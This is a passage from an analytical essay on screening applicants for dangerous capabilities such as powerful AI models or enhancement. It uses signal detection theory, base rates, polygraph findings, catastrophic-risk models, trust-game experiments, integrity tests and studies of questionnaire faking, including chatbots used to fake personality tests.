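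The imaginary screen is also better than almost any that exists. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns (2022) measure how well a test separates two groups, here the dangerous and the harmless, with a number called d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the tester sets the cut-off so that both error rates are equal, a d′ of 1 gives errors of about 30 percent and a d′ of 2 gives about 15 percent. Reducing both to 5 percent requires a d′ above 3, which researchers rarely report. Common diagnostic tests have values between 1 and 2.

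The developer's screen would need a d′ of about 2.9. With a more ordinary d′ of 1.5, it could still catch 9 of the 10 misusers, but it would also flag about 410,000 harmless people.

### Moving the threshold

A developer can reduce its 50,000 false positives by demanding more evidence before it flags anyone, but it will then miss more misusers. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this tradeoff with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease. Pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer healthy patients but misses more diseased ones. Only a test with less overlap between the two groups would reduce both errors.

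The National Research Council applied this reasoning to 10,000 imaginary government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. This was generous, since the Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data and expected lower accuracy in real screening. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

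| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the second threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. Even then, 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

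Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt among criminal suspects, because far more of them are guilty. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. So an investigator who has long had good results with a test may be wrong to recommend it for screening. The National Research Council calculated that a test produces about 1,000 times as many false positives for each liar caught when 1 person in 1,000 is lying as when 1 in 2 is.

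If the AI developer gave this polygraph test to its million applicants, the first threshold would stop 8 of the 10 misusers and about 160,000 harmless people. The second would stop 2 misusers and about 3,900 harmless people. Neither is attractive, but an institution would probably find the second more tempting, because it would bring far fewer complaints from people wrongly refused, and the institution usually hears nothing from the misusers it admits.

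Officials may then wrongly treat a pass as proof that someone is safe. In several American agencies, the Council encountered a widespread belief that passing a polygraph clears someone of suspicion. It judged that three such tests over 15 years, at the lenient thresholds then in use, would probably not have caught Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, before he had done considerable damage.

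### Adding a second test

The developer could try to screen better by adding a second test. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and the two are independent. Then a misuser who passes one test is no more likely than other misusers to pass the other, and a harmless person who fails one is no more likely than other harmless people to fail the other. The developer can refuse applicants whom either test flags, or only those whom both flag.

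| Rule for refusing an applicant | Misusers stopped, out of 10 (on average) | Harmless applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| The first test flags them | 9 | about 50,000 |
| Either test flags them | 9.9 | about 97,500 |
| Both tests flag them | 8.1 | about 2,500 |

Under the "either" rule, a misuser gets in only by passing both tests, which has a probability of 10 percent × 10 percent, or 1 percent, so sensitivity rises to 99 percent. A harmless applicant must also pass both tests, and the probability of that is only 95 percent × 95 percent, or 90.25 percent. Under the "both" rule, sensitivity falls to 90 percent × 90 percent, or 81 percent, but a harmless applicant is rejected only after failing both tests, which has a probability of 5 percent × 5 percent, or 0.25 percent.

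The second rule stops about one fewer misuser than the first but refuses 47,500 fewer harmless people. If the developer had four independent tests and refused only applicants flagged by all four, it would stop 6.6 misusers on average and refuse only about 6 harmless people. If anyone had four such tests, the rarity of misusers would be a much smaller problem for screening.

Real tests are unlikely to be independent, though. Suppose the one misuser who passes the first test does so because she is a practised liar, and she passes the second because it also depends on what she chooses to reveal. Under the "either" rule, the developer then stops the same 9 misusers as before but refuses up to 47,500 more harmless people. She may also be the most dangerous of the ten, if Althaus and Baumann are right about malevolent people with good self-control.

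Harmless people can fail twice for the same reason too. The National Research Council notes that anxiety about being tested affects the bodily responses a polygraph measures. Someone frightened in the first session will probably be frightened in the second. If the same 50,000 harmless people failed both tests, the "both" rule would clear none of them.

Swets and colleagues describe statistical rules that address part of the problem by weighting each piece of evidence only by what it adds to the rest. Otherwise an assessor counts the same information twice and becomes overconfident. But a statistician needs known cases to estimate how much two tests overlap, and there are hardly any of catastrophic misuse. In 2003 the Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining security tests in sequence, as doctors do, but found no serious investigations of whether this worked.

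It makes sense to choose tests that people would have to beat in different ways. A liar who can charm an interviewer can't use that charm to pass a check of the server logs at her last job.

### More people with access, and more harm from each

The developer's screen admits 1 misuser from a million applicants. If 100 million people applied and the base rate stayed the same, the screen would admit 100. To keep that number at 1, it would have to miss only 1 misuser in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10.

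Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a simple model to estimate how long civilisation would survive if one person could end it. E is the number of people, groups or states with the means to do so, and P is each one's probability of doing so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

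If 10,000 people have the means and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of using it in a year, the median time until someone does is about 700 years, and the risk reaches 1 percent after about 10 years. If a million people have the means, the median falls to about 7 years. To bring the risk back to 1 percent over 10 years, each person's yearly chance would have to fall to about 1 in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature.

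He searched a database of medical research to guess how large E might become. Between 2008 and 2015, more than 1.5 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them published at least five. He concedes that far fewer were engineering organisms. These people had relevant skills, but nobody has shown that such skills will ever be enough to end civilisation.

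Sotos gives every holder the same P, but screening can help only if some holders are more dangerous than others. If P is an average over a few dangerous people and many harmless ones, a screen that stops 90 percent of the dangerous ones cuts P by nearly 90 percent and lengthens the median survival time nearly tenfold. Giving the technology to ten times as many people would cancel that gain. P also covers accidents and incompetence. If these account for half of P, a perfect screen for bad intentions would only double the median survival time.

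The model also makes the strong assumptions that E and P stay constant, that the holders act independently, and that the first attempt always succeeds. If E grows by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years shrinks to about 190. Allowing for first attempts that fail greatly lengthens the estimate. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, each of 10 billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before extinction. With the same number of people and the same P, Sotos's own formula gives a median of about six hours. The formula is useful for seeing how risk grows with access, but it shouldn't be used to predict when the world will end.

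Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a similar but less mechanical argument. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Human motives vary so widely that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy a city even if doing so greatly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and can't be deterred. He also assumes that states can't watch people closely enough to stop them in time.

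The number of misusers a society can tolerate depends on how much harm each can do. If each bomb destroys one city, civilisation might survive a few bombers, and destroying it would take hundreds. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a pathogen that kills billions, one successful team would be enough. A screen that misses 1 misuser in 10 might be tolerable in the first case and useless in the second.

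For this reason Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of apocalyptic people would help much. He estimates that halving it might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Suppose there are 8,000 such people in the world and a new technology would bring down civilisation if enough of them used it. Nobody knows how many would be enough, so we can treat each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, as equally likely. Cutting the 8,000 to 4,000 would then help only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 8 percent. Even removing 90 percent of them would cut the risk by only about a quarter.

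This argument depends on the technology being easy to use and widely available. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Bostrom himself considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He also makes an exception for dangerous technologies that at first need special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only the staff of certain laboratories can use them. Closer screening of applicants for those jobs could meaningfully reduce the risk and allow time for other defences. The first years of cognitive enhancement or of a powerful AI model might be similar, provided that nobody steals or copies the capability.

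### Choosing a few people

So far the developer has admitted everyone it had no reason to refuse. The enhancement laboratory has an easier task because it can reject people on faint suspicion. Suppose it has 50 places and the same million applicants. If it chose people by lottery from all of them, the chance of including at least one of the 10 misusers would be about 1 in 2,000. Limiting the lottery to applicants who had passed the developer's screen would lower that chance to about 1 in 19,000.

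The laboratory might go further and take only the highest scorers on a test of trustworthiness. On a bell curve, the top 1 percent of scorers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean score. If the test has a validity coefficient of 0.3, their average on the trait is 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. This assumes that the trait also follows a bell curve and rises steadily with the score, and that nobody games the test.

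An advantage of 0.8 standard deviations is modest but useful. About one in five of the people selected would still be less trustworthy than the average applicant. The improvement is larger at the dangerous end. On the same assumptions, only about 1 in 1,800 of those selected would come from the least trustworthy 1 percent of applicants. Extending the calculation to people as rare as 1 in 100,000 would be rash, because nobody has checked whether the bell curve or the correlation holds that far out.

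Faking could make the selection riskier than a lottery. The top 1 percent of a million applicants is 10,000 people. If all 10 misusers knew how to give perfect answers, they would all be in that group, and 1 in every 1,000 top scorers would be a misuser. The laboratory's chance of including at least one among its 50 would be about 5 percent, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a lottery. Even if only one misuser faked his way into the top group, the risk would be ten times that of a lottery.

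A cautious laboratory could therefore use its tests only to exclude people, then choose by lottery among those who pass. It would lose the 0.8 standard deviations, but a misuser who had learned to give perfect answers would have no advantage over anyone else who passed.

### Where to set the threshold

Refusing an applicant makes sense if admitting them would do more harm on average than refusing them. If p is the probability that an applicant is a misuser, the developer should refuse when

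p × (harm from admitting a misuser) > (1 − p) × (harm from refusing a harmless applicant).

An estimate of the harm from admitting a misuser should account for the chance that the attempted misuse fails and the chance that the person would have gotten the same capability elsewhere if refused.

Among a million applicants, those the screen flags include about 5,600 harmless people for every misuser, and those who pass include about 950,000. Refusing everyone flagged is worthwhile if one admitted misuser does more harm than 5,600 wrongful refusals. If one misuser does more harm than 950,000 wrongful refusals, the developer shouldn't admit anybody, even those who passed. The screen therefore affects the right decision only when the harm lies between those two figures, which is about $56 million to $9.5 billion if a wrongful refusal costs $10,000.

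A hacking tool might fall within that range. A pathogen that could kill millions is far above it, so this screen alone could never justify giving a million people the means to make one. The worse the capability, the more the developer must rely on withholding it or controlling how people use it.

Swets and colleagues give a general rule for placing the cut-off on a test score. Engineers worked it out for signal detection in 1954. In a simplified form, the developer should flag any score that is at least S times as common among misusers as among harmless applicants, where

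S = (number of harmless applicants / number of misusers) × (harm from refusing a harmless applicant / harm from admitting a misuser).

(In the full version, each harm also includes the lost benefit of the correct decision.) If there are 100,000 harmless applicants per misuser, and a misuser does as much harm as 10,000 wrongful refusals, S is 10. If a misuser does as much harm as a million wrongful refusals, S falls to 0.1, and the developer should refuse even some people whose scores are several times more typical of harmless applicants than of misusers.

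The National Research Council advised against using numerical cost-benefit analysis to settle polygraph policy. It considered the evidence too weak and saw no scientific basis for weighing the capture of a spy against a laboratory's morale. Those objections are fair, but every threshold implies how many false accusations are acceptable to avoid missing one spy, and calculating that number at least gives people something specific to dispute.

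A weak screen is easiest to justify when excluding someone does little harm. The Council notes that denying a job to a nuclear physicist probably harms both the government and the applicant more than denying one to a prospective baggage screener. Denying someone an enhancement also does little harm when almost nobody has it yet.

A weak screen can also be worth having if a better examination follows. Narrowing a million applicants to 50,000 who include 9 of the 10 misusers helps an investigator. Reviewing each of them for an hour would occupy about 28 people for a year, which a large company could afford. But this works only if an hour is enough to tell misusers from other applicants. Doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, and the Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph.

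Reviewers who can check only a few people at a time may do no better by concentrating on those with the worst scores than by checking at random. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, found this to be true of security checks triggered by ethnicity or nationality, because officers waste effort rechecking the same harmless people. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* describes the better method, which is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, so that someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist faces three times as many checks. The result assumes that officers don't remember whom they have already cleared, so a developer that keeps good records could do better.

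Finally, a screen may deter misusers from applying. Each one who stays away lowers the base rate without having to be identified, although the screen may put off harmless applicants too. The Council thought that polygraph tests probably do deter some people, but it found little scientific evidence on what makes deterrence work. Uncertainty seems to help. According to Scurich and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration chooses passengers for faster airport checks partly at random, so that an attacker can't count on getting through quickly by looking low-risk. Deterrence depends on what applicants believe about a screen rather than on how well it works, so a developer that publishes its error rates may deter fewer misusers.

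## What questionnaires and behavioural tests predict

Researchers can check a test of trustworthiness against small betrayals at little expense, though they cannot check it against catastrophes. Economists measure small betrayals with the trust game, in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Psychologists give people a chance to lie for cash, and employers compare test scores with theft and other misconduct at work.

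### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. Two strangers, a sender and a recipient, start with $10 each. The sender can pass any part of their $10 to the recipient, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. The recipient then decides how much to give back, and the game ends.

Suppose the sender passes $5. The recipient gets $15 and now has $25. If the recipient returns $7.50, the sender finishes with $12.50 and the recipient with $17.50, so both have gained. But the recipient could also keep all $25, and the sender couldn't do anything about it.

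Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. If everyone were purely selfish, recipients would return nothing and senders, expecting this, would send nothing. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that senders in the original experiment sent 51.6 percent of their money on average, and recipients returned about 90 percent of the amount sent.

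Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, examined whether a questionnaire can predict who will behave well in this game. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a slightly different version:

1. The sender gets $15 and the recipient gets nothing.
2. In half of the pairs, the recipient can promise to return at least as much as the sender passes. The promise isn't binding.
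3. The sender passes all, some or none of the $15.
4. The experimenters double it.
5. The recipient returns all, some or none of the doubled money.

If the sender passes $4, for example, the recipient gets $8. If the recipient returns $1, the sender finishes with $12, $3 less than they started with. The partners met before playing, but the assistants who read the decisions never saw the players, so no experimenter knew who had done what.

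Senders passed $12.41 on average and got $12.30 back, so they lost almost nothing by trusting recipients. The average recipient returned 45.5 percent of what they received, and twelve returned nothing.

The students' ratings of their own trustworthiness did not predict how much money they returned. Those who rated themselves as more trustworthy returned slightly less, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Questions about how often they lied to friends, parents and acquaintances did only a little better. The best predictor was an index of three questions about other people: whether most people can be trusted, whether they try to be fair, and whether they try to be helpful. Its correlation with the money returned was 0.34. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people judge others partly by themselves, so trustworthy people tend to think that others are trustworthy too.

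If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.34 means that about 61 percent of the people in the top half of the index would also be in the top half for returning money, compared with 50 percent if people were chosen by coin toss. With only about 90 recipients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.51. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness* mentions that Fehr and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2003, with survey answers predicting trust but not trustworthiness. Even if the finding is right, these questions would not work as a screen for long, because applicants would soon learn to say that they think well of people.

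The promises didn't help tell the recipients apart, because all but one of the 47 who could make a promise did. They did affect behaviour, as 68 percent of recipients with the promise option returned exactly what the sender had passed, compared with 48 percent of those without it. But the average return was about the same in both groups, because fewer recipients with the option were selfish and fewer were generous. Asking people who apply for access to sign a pledge might therefore be worthwhile, but their willingness to sign would reveal almost nothing about their trustworthiness.

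How much recipients returned also depended on who the sender was. After allowing for other differences, they returned about 17 percentage points less of their money to someone from another country, and more to people they had known for longer. Senders whose fathers had graduated from college finished the game with $14.75 on average, compared with $9.29 for those whose fathers hadn't. So a student who treated one classmate fairly could still cheat another. This is a problem for any selection panel, because applicants have a strong incentive to treat its members well.

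Later experiments studied far more varied groups. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) analysed online games played by 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US. Each player had 10 units of currency, such as dollars or euros, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. Everyone played both sender and recipient. As recipients, they stated in advance how much they would return for each whole amount from 0 to 10 they might be sent. On average, players sent 60 percent of their money and returned 34 percent of what they had available.

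The two studies calculated the share of money returned differently, so comparing their results does not show that Harvard students are more trustworthy than the general public. Kovacs and colleagues counted the recipient's own 10 units as money available to return, while recipients in Glaeser's Harvard study had no money of their own. A recipient who gets 15 units and sends half of them back would score 50 percent on Glaeser's measure and 30 percent on Kovacs's.

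The same people also played a dictator game, in which they could give some of another 10 units to a stranger who had nothing and no say. Their generosity in this game explained about 10 percent of the variation in how much they returned in the trust game (a correlation of about 0.3), more than any other factor. This suggests that the trust game partly measures generosity, which is different from trustworthiness. A recipient in the standard game hasn't agreed to return anything. Someone who would never share a windfall might still strictly follow the terms on which they were given a powerful AI model, and a generous person might break those terms by sharing it with friends.

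Results in trust games also depend on the rules. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that recipients sent back less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenter multiplied the money they were sent by a smaller number. Johnson and Mislin's earlier *Cultures of Kindness*, which covered 84 replications and 11,913 people, attributed about 30 percent of the variation in average trustworthiness between replications to differences in procedure. An institution therefore couldn't apply a passing score from one version of the game to another.

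In the larger review, hiding players' decisions from the experimenter as well as from each other had no significant effect on behaviour, which is mildly encouraging. Glaucon would have predicted that people behave worse when unobserved, but the shepherd in his story could gain a kingdom, far more than the players could.

A single game is also a very small sample of anyone's conduct. Glaeser and colleagues took a second measure of trust by asking students how much they would value an envelope containing $10, addressed to them, that an assistant would drop in a public place. Trusting people should value it more, because they expect a stranger to post it. The correlation between the students' answers and their trust in the main game was only 0.16, even though they did both in one session. The study had no second measure of trustworthiness, but a laboratory that wanted to judge applicants by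 such games would need many of them.

### Personality and cheating

*Who Is Trustworthy?* (Levine, Bitterly, Cohen and Schweitzer, 2018) compared how well several personality traits predicted behaviour in economic games. The best predictor was guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect to feel bad about doing wrong. A typical question asks how uncomfortable a person would feel about keeping extra change that a shop assistant gave them by mistake.

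Guilt-prone people behaved better mainly when they felt responsible for what happened to someone else. This sense of responsibility is closer than general generosity to what an institution wants from people who hold dangerous capabilities. It also suggests that, after selection, it would help to make people aware of who would suffer if they misused their access. But the question about extra change has an obvious right answer, which an applicant can give without feeling any guilt.

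The trait most relevant to outright cheating is honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. One common questionnaire includes a version of Glaucon's question about the ring: would you steal a million dollars if you knew you could never get caught?

Psychologists test the honesty-humility trait with games in which lying is profitable and safe. In one version, a participant rolls a die in private and wins money by reporting a particular number. If 600 people play, about 100 should win honestly, so if 300 claim to have won, about 200 of the 500 losers (40 percent) must have lied. The researchers can't tell which winners were lying, but they can check whether people with low honesty-humility scores claim to win more often.

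*Who Lies?* (Heck, Thielmann, Moshagen and Hilbig, 2018) reanalysed many experiments in which people could cheat for real money. People who scored higher on honesty-humility cheated less, and no other basic personality trait improved the prediction once honesty-humility was taken into account. This is some of the best evidence that a questionnaire can measure something relevant to trustworthiness, because participants' behaviour somewhat matched how they had described their own character.

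The die game would make a poor screen, though. Someone who claims to win ten rolls out of ten is almost certainly lying, since an honest player has about a 1 in 60 million chance of doing so. But a careful cheat might claim only four wins, and a rule that flagged four or more wins would also flag about 7 percent of honest players. More rolls would help, but they would also give the cheat more time to work out the purpose of the game.

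*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined a much wider range of studies, covering many traits and several economic games. Honesty-humility again predicted kinder behaviour, but the associations were mostly modest and varied with the situation. For example, concern for other people matters most when someone has the chance to exploit another person, while a tendency to retaliate matters only if there is something to retaliate against. A test that predicts behaviour well in one game may therefore predict it badly in another, and presumably also when someone could misuse a real capability.

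Tests of the dark traits produce similar results. In *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler call the common factor behind these traits D. People high in D put their own benefit first, accept or even enjoy the harm this does to others, and hold beliefs that justify it. Althaus and Baumann list spitefulness, egoism and moral disengagement (talking oneself out of moral standards) among its features, along with the better-known dark traits. Moshagen and colleagues found that D predicted a range of selfish and unethical behaviour, including some with real money at stake.

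Giving applicants questionnaires for both honesty-humility and D (the dark factor of personality) would add little to giving them just one, because much of what D measures is close to the opposite of honesty-humility and the same lies would work on both.

### Judging strangers by their faces

Some interviewers trust their own impressions of a person more than a questionnaire. People form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness within a fraction of a second. They tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy, and they can easily mistake this agreement for evidence that their impressions are accurate.

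In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (2013), Rule and colleagues showed people photographs of others whose conduct was known, including some who had cheated and some who hadn't. The judges agreed with one another, but their impressions didn't distinguish those who had cheated from those who hadn't. In a paper published the same year, however, Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys found that people could detect trustworthy players slightly better than chance from tightly cropped photographs. Even if this is right, the effect is too small to help anyone choose whom to enhance.

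False impressions of trustworthiness can do harm. Wilson and Rule found in 2015 that among convicted murderers in Florida, those with less trustworthy-looking faces were more likely to have been sentenced to death. They found the same pattern among people who had been sentenced and later exonerated, so it can't be explained by faces revealing guilt.

A conversation might reveal more than a photograph, but the Harvard experiment gives little reason for confidence. The senders there had met their partners and filled in a form with them about the friends they had in common. Recipients from another country went on to return much less, yet senders didn't trust them significantly less. (The estimate was imprecise, and some senders may have been reluctant to act on a suspicion about nationality.)

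Althaus and Baumann think most people overestimate their ability to detect malevolent traits in others, and that this is one reason there is so little demand for better tests. They add that people tend to see their political opponents as malevolent and overlook the misdeeds of their own side. An interviewer who relies on instinct could favour their own side in the same way and sincerely believe they were judging character.

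### Integrity tests in hiring

Employers have much more experience with paper tests of honesty than economists do. Sackett and Harris reported that at least 5,000 companies used such tests in 1984, many of them to reduce staff theft.

The tests come in two main types. Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as how many employees steal, how severely a company should punish theft, and whether the applicant has ever taken anything from an employer. The purpose of personality-based tests is less obvious. Their questions cover traits such as self-control, hostility, thrill-seeking and respect for rules, and employers use the answers to predict trouble at work.

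The usual explanation for why a thief would give damaging answers to an overt test is that thieves think stealing is normal. Someone who believes that everybody takes things from work may see no danger in saying so, and may even think that an applicant who denied it would look like a liar. In the Harvard result, people similarly revealed something about themselves by describing others.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined hundreds of results in 1993 and concluded that integrity tests were substantially valid for predicting both job performance and misconduct. In 2012, Van Iddekinge and colleagues selected studies by stricter standards and found much lower validity, especially for job performance. When Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens reconsidered the evidence on many hiring methods in 2022, their estimate of how well integrity tests predict job performance fell between the two earlier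 ones.

The tests are useful for decisions about dangerous capabilities only if they predict misconduct, because an enhancement laboratory has easier ways to find out whether someone is a productive worker. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the tests predicted misconduct better than performance, but the result depended heavily on how researchers had measured misconduct.

#### Self-reported outcomes

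In many studies, employees take an integrity test and later fill in an anonymous survey about what they have stolen or how often they have pretended to be ill. The tests predict these admissions much better than they predict company records or supervisors' reports.

Suppose 20 of 100 employees steal, and half of the thieves lie about it. The test flags the ten candid thieves, who admit to dishonest attitudes, and passes everyone else. In a later survey, the same ten admit to theft and the liars deny it. The test has a perfect correlation of 1 with admitted theft, because it flagged everyone who confessed and nobody else, so the researchers count the ten liars as correctly passed. But the test missed half of the thieves, and its correlation with actual theft is only 0.67.

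Company records, by contrast, miss employees who steal without getting caught, so a test that predicts theft well might still correlate only weakly with recorded theft. The true validity for misconduct probably lies between the two kinds of estimate. But both kinds of study miss people who lie well and don't get caught, and these are the people an access screen most needs to identify.

#### Publishers' own studies

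Companies that sell integrity tests also produced much of the research on them. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the tests predicted job performance better in these studies than in studies by other researchers. The companies have an obvious incentive not to publish disappointing results.

This doesn't prove that the publishers did anything wrong. They may have run larger or better-designed studies, and they know their own tests well. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt replied in 2012 that the stricter review had left out much relevant evidence. But anyone who wants to use such a test to decide who gets dangerous capabilities should ask for results from researchers who don't sell it.

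#### Statistical corrections

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to adjust the observed correlations. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.20 between an integrity test and supervisors' ratings. Ratings are unreliable, so this figure understates how well the test predicts real performance. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, meaning that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at 0.5, the corrected value is 0.20 / √0.5, or 0.28.

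A second correction deals with people who never entered the study. If the company rejected the applicants with the worst scores, the remaining employees have a narrower range of scores, which makes the test look weaker than it would among all applicants. If r is the correlation among employees and u is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores, then

correlation among applicants = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)).

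With r at 0.28 and u at 1.5, this gives 0.40. The two corrections have doubled the original figure without any new data.

Either correction can be reasonable, but Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had often applied the second too generously. Many studies tested current employees who had been hired without the test, so there was little reason to think that the range of their scores was unusually narrow. Without the second correction, the estimate in the example would stay at 0.28.

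The practical difference is smaller than the academic dispute might suggest. If test scores and the quality being predicted both follow bell curves, a validity of 0.28 means that about 59 percent of people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half for that quality. At the more optimistic 0.40, about 63 percent would be, so a laboratory would still be wrong about more than a third of the people it thought were better than average.

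### Faking

Applicants for a life-changing enhancement would have a strong incentive to look good on a questionnaire, but most studies of personality and cheating use volunteers who have none.

In 2006, Birkeland and colleagues combined studies that compared job applicants' answers to personality questionnaires with those of people who had nothing at stake. The applicants described themselves more favourably, particularly on conscientiousness and emotional stability, which employers tend to want.

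Faking can change the ranking of applicants only if some people exaggerate more than others. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 100 of them raise their scores by one standard deviation by faking. If they would otherwise have scored like everyone else, they will win about 33 places instead of about 10. If they raise their scores by two standard deviations, they will win about 61.

The screen works no better if the laboratory uses it only to reject the 100 worst scorers. If fakers had an advantage of one standard deviation, the laboratory would reject only about 1 of the 100 fakers, along with about 99 of the 900 others. An honest applicant would be roughly eight times as likely to fail as a faker. The real gap might be smaller, because people who fake a trustworthiness test may be less trustworthy to begin with and so would score lower without faking.

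Test designers have tried to make faking harder. Some include questions to catch people who claim to be implausibly perfect, such as whether the applicant has ever told a lie. But these questions can wrongly flag the few people who really are unusually virtuous, and they can miss a well-prepared faker who admits to some small faults. Other designers use forced-choice questionnaires, which make it less obvious which answer the institution wants. The applicant has to choose between two statements that sound about equally attractive, such as one about being careful and one about being kind.

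Chatbots may have removed much of this protection. In *Can a computer outfake a human?* (2024), Phillips and Robie gave four AI chatbots a job description and asked them to answer personality tests as an ideal candidate would. They compared the results with those of students given similar instructions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did best overall and outperformed the students on both forced-choice and ordinary questions.

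The models in that study are now well behind the best available, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to do worse. An unsupervised questionnaire could end up measuring mainly whether an applicant was willing to use a chatbot. Using one would be some evidence of dishonesty, but it would raise the applicant's score.

Supervising the test would stop people from copying answers, but not from practising with a chatbot beforehand. Such practice matters because faking used to require some insight into what the tester wanted. Althaus and Baumann worry that clever people can deceive a questionnaire, but with a good enough coach, an applicant who isn't very clever could do it too.

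### The people missing from the studies

Even when people don't fake their responses, researchers might be studying the wrong people, because so much research on psychopathy uses prisoners and diagnosed patients. Suppose a town has 100 extremely callous people, half of them impulsive and half self-controlled. If 40 percent of the impulsive ones and 4 percent of the self-controlled ones end up in prison, a researcher who visits the prison will meet 20 impulsive people and 2 self-controlled ones. About 91 percent of the callous people in the sample will be impulsive, compared with 50 percent in the town. A test based on this sample would probably treat impulsiveness as a warning sign and self-control as a reassurance.

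Althaus and Baumann also suggest that the most dangerous people may deliberately display a personality completely unlike their real one. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries working tirelessly for the greater good, and people often believed them. If so, a very high score for humility and altruism might come from someone who has these traits or from someone faking them. Films and news stories may make the problem worse, because they usually depict psychopaths as impulsive killers with long criminal records, who are relatively easy to recognise.

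Recruiting ordinary people instead of prisoners avoids this bias, but the samples are probably too small to include anyone who would misuse a capability catastrophically. If 1 person in 100,000 would do so, there is only about a 7 percent chance that the 7,236 people in Kovacs and colleagues' trust games included even one. The Harvard study almost certainly included none. These studies can show whether a test distinguishes fairly honest people from slightly dishonest ones, but their results would look the same even if the most dangerous people could all pass it.

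Some researchers still think better measures are achievable. In *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, Jamie Harris (2024) argues for work on tests that are hard to manipulate. (X-risks are threats to humanity's survival or future, and s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.) He suggests using these tests on politicians, staff at AI companies and other people in influential positions, either as one piece of evidence among several or with a fixed cut-off.

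Harris thinks the subject is neglected, so some progress should be easy. Governments and employers already accept security clearances, reference checks and personality tests, so new kinds of screening are less outlandish than they might sound. Small organisations inspired by effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good) could try the tests first, and companies that screen job candidates might eventually sell them at a profit. Harris argues that a noisy test is probably better than none.

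This last claim is too optimistic if the noise includes faking, because an institution that picks the highest scorers could then do worse than one that picks at random. Personnel psychologists have worked for decades on faking and on questionnaires that resist it, so the subject is less neglected than it first appears. The measures that are hardest to manipulate also tend to be the least precise, so a questionnaire that people can fake may still be a better predictor than a disguised test that they can't.

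Trying the tests at small, idealistic organisations would show whether staff tolerate them and how much they cost. It would provide very little evidence about whether the tests catch dangerous people, because such organisations employ too few people to produce many cases.

A more promising approach is to test people without telling them. Some police forces stage situations in which an officer could steal money or ignore misconduct. The officer can't just give the approved answer, as on a questionnaire, and can't easily prepare for a situation that looks like ordinary work. A developer could similarly give users of a restricted AI model a tempting opportunity to break its rules. But realistic tests take a lot of staff time, and people who expect them may behave well everywhere for as long as they think someone could be watching. That might be good enough if the institution can keep them suspecting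 this indefinitely.

### Small temptations and large ones

A recipient in the Harvard game could gain at most $30 by cheating, and nobody in the six-country study could earn more than 40 units of currency. Many people who would behave badly for $15 million would still return $15 to a classmate, so returning it shows only that a person won't behave badly for $15.

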